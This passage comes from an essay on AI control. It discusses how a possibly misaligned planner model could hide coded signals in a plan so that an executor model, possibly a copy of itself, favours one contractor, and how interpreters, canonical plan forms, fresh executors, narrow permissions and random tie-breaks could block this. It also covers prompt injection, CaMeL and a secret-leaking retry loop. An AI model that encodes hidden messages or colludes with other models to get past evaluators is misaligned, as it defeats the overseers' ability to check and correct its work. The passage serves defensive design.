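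A short list can waste a planner's ability, because the planner can't choose a plan that the company didn't think of. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a way to benefit from an oracle's choice when its merits are hard to judge. For research projects, they would fund the oracle's recommendation and another project drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The company could similarly test the planner's preferred copying tool against a randomly drawn alternative on a sample of files, and keep the preferred tool only if it was clearly better. An ordinary script should run the trial instead of the executor, because rewarding the planner for results that the executor produces could encourage the two to develop a code, as it did in the loan experiment.

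### Interfaces between specialists

Some intermediate designs let the planner propose new ideas, but not in free prose. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposes building large systems from narrow specialists that communicate through fixed interfaces. Each specialist would receive tasks and return results in the notation of its field, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications.

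His example is an engineering system. One component discusses the requirements with the user, and another turns them into a formal task description. A third translates formal descriptions back into something the user can understand. The specialists that design the product work only with the formal version.

This suggests an answer to the objection that evaluators need explanations and a canonical plan without comments has none. A separate system could write the explanation from the canonical plan. The evaluator would get readable prose, and none of the planner's own phrasing would reach the executor.

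Drexler also proposes that the system store good designs in canonical representations that are as short as possible. The short versions contain less information and usually apply to more tasks. Writing about the insides of AI systems, he remarks that "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded". Likewise, if the converter can find a shorter plan that does the same thing, it can replace the original without knowing why the planner made it longer.

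He concludes that these techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine narrow specialists into a system with broad and effectively unconstrained abilities. A fixed notation also leaves the planner free to choose between two equally good designs.

### An executor that cannot read the code

The executor in the archive example is a model, so it could learn a code. A deterministic interpreter is an ordinary program that always performs the same action for a given plan entry, so it can't act on a code that nobody built into it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which a system checks the finished plan against fixed security policies and nothing may change the plan afterwards.

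CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a working system of this general kind. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program, which an interpreter runs. A second model handles emails, web pages and other outside material, but it can only return values and can't use tools. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and blocks an action if the security policy doesn't allow data from that source to be used there.

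CaMeL is designed to stop prompt injection, meaning attacks through instructions planted in outside material. It treats the planner as trusted. The system protects the planner's program from outside material but doesn't check it for messages from a misaligned planner. CaMeL's interpreter is still relevant to hidden signals because it can't respond to such a message.

Even so, a program can pass text to a model that can pick up a hidden signal. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates CaMeL's approach with a three-line program for sending someone's schedule to their boss. The first line reads the calendar, the second passes the result to a model with an instruction in ordinary English to format it, and the third sends the email. A planner could hide a signal in the phrasing of that instruction, and the model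 that receives it might be a copy of the planner. The company could prevent this by writing such instructions itself and letting the planner choose among them.

Programs are also hard to put into canonical form. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing, so a planner that can write any program will always have equivalent versions to choose from. A list of steps without loops or conditions is much easier to standardise.

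### What the restrictions cost

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility (how well it did its assigned work) on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether agents can do useful work while resisting prompt injection.

The checks cause this loss, and the comparison doesn't show how much the interpreter reduces performance relative to an ordinary agent. The loss may also be avoidable. Garby and colleagues built their own agent with checks that are always on, and it did about as well as CaMeL without its checks. It resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. They compared their own system with a competitor's on one set of tasks, so the result needs confirmation elsewhere.

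They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One came from an ordinary loop outside the interpreter that retried failed programs. Whether the policy blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so each attempt could reveal one bit, and enough attempts could reveal the whole secret. A company that lets its planner resubmit rejected plans should be wary for a similar reason, since each approval or rejection gives the planner information about what the evaluator will accept.

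The restrictions suit some tasks well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service chatbot that can only choose among set actions, such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order. They accept that agents restricted in this way can't solve arbitrary tasks, but they consider the added security worth the loss of generality.

*RunAgent* (2026) is close to the opposite extreme. It takes a plan in ordinary language, and at each step models decide whether to use a language model, write code or call a tool. If a step keeps failing, a language model supplies a response so that the plan can continue. An executor like this can finish jobs that would make an interpreter halt, but a hidden signal could influence any of its choices.

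Much of the executor's discretion depends on whether it can change the plan after a failure. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* distinguishes a predefined plan, which stays the same even if a step goes wrong, from sequential planning, in which the agent may revise the remaining steps after each result. If the archive's new storage fills up halfway through, a predefined plan will probably fail. A sequential executor can look for more space, and it may then have to hire a contractor that wasn't in the plan.

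### Other ways to limit the executor

When a job needs judgement, the company can still use a model but choose and confine it with care.

| Executor | Can it read the signal? | Can it favour Hartwell? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter with a fixed rule for close offers | No | No | It stops when something unforeseen happens |
| Model from another developer | Less likely | Yes, if it knows the code | It may misunderstand the plan |
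| Fresh model for each step | Only if the signal is in what it receives | Not if it sees only the offers | It can't use what earlier steps revealed |
| Model with narrow permissions | Yes | Yes, if it does the hiring | Somebody has to set the permissions |

A model from another developer is less likely to share the planner's habits. A canonical form makes such a model more practical as an executor, because a fixed vocabulary leaves less to misunderstand. The company could also keep several executors and pick one at random after approval, so the planner wouldn't know which model it was writing for. It is unclear how much any of these measures would help. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interactions between AI systems, lists both restricted communication protocols and the effect of similarity on collusion among the topics it would like to fund.

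Removing the executor's memory prevents what it read in the plan from influencing the later decision. Drexler considers it good engineering in any case to start each task with the system in the same fixed state, since that makes behaviour consistent and errors easier to trace. In the archive example, one model would do the labelling and a fresh one would compare the contractors' offers. The second model might know the code, but it would never see the order of the steps.

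Whether a reset removes the signal depends on the method. The programming language that Garby and colleagues developed has separate commands for copying and clearing a model's conversation. Copying lets several tasks start from the same background without affecting one another, but if that background includes the plan, every copy will contain the signal. Clearing the conversation removes the signal from it. The company also has to check for other forms of memory, such as notes that an earlier model left in a shared folder.

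Starting with a fresh model also discards useful information, such as the fact that one contractor missed two deadlines last month. The company could give the new model a delivery record in a fixed format, which would keep that fact without keeping everything else an earlier executor might have passed on.

Narrow permissions limit the damage that an executor can do. The model that copies files doesn't need access to payments, and a model that hires contractors doesn't need permission to delete anything. But permissions can't correct a biased choice among allowed actions. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a malicious calendar entry can't add a step to an email assistant's fixed list, but it can change the email's text. Similarly, an executor that must be allowed to hire either contractor can always hire Hartwell.

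For that decision, the company has to reduce the executor's discretion. It could tell the executor to take the cheapest offer that meets the deadline and to break ties with a random draw. The executor should not decide what counts as a tie, because it could avoid the draw by rating Hartwell's offer slightly higher. Price and completion date are easy to compare automatically, but quality of work is not, so if quality matters, somebody or something has to judge it.

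### Detail in the plan and discretion in the executor

An executor with less discretion needs a more detailed plan. A capable model can work out how long to wait for a slow server, how often to retry and what to do with a damaged file, but an interpreter needs instructions for each of these. If each of the archive plan's ten steps needs three extra settings, and each setting has four acceptable values, the planner gains 30 choices that can carry 60 bits of a hidden message, about three times the original 19.5.

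The interpreter can't read a message in those settings. But another model might read the plan later, for instance to revise it after a failure, and the extra detail would give the planner more room to communicate with that model.

More detail also gives the planner more direct control. With an interpreter, the plan has to specify exactly how to compare the contractors' offers. A planner that prefers Hartwell could propose giving extra weight to contractors near the depot, knowing that Hartwell's yard is next door. Any competent reader can follow this rule and see whom it favours, so it is no longer a hidden signal. The evaluator might still overlook the effect, but it can test the rule on a few invented offers, which is far easier than searching the plan for an unknown code.

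Much of the conflict disappears if the company supplies the detail. A company that has moved many archives can set the waiting times, the number of retries and the rule for comparing offers before it asks for a plan. The planner then has few choices in which to encode a message, and the executor makes few decisions that a message could influence. But for a large job such as developing a new drug, nobody has a complete set of defaults, so either the planner has to write the details or the executor has to work them out.

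The company can choose separately for each step. If the evaluator can check the details of a step, a detailed entry and an interpreter are the safer combination. If the step needs judgement that nobody can write down in advance, a short entry and a fresh model with narrow permissions leave less room for a signal. In the archive plan, an interpreter could carry out the file operations, and a model that has never seen the plan could compare the offers. That model must not receive anything in the planner's own words, including the job description that the contractors bid on.
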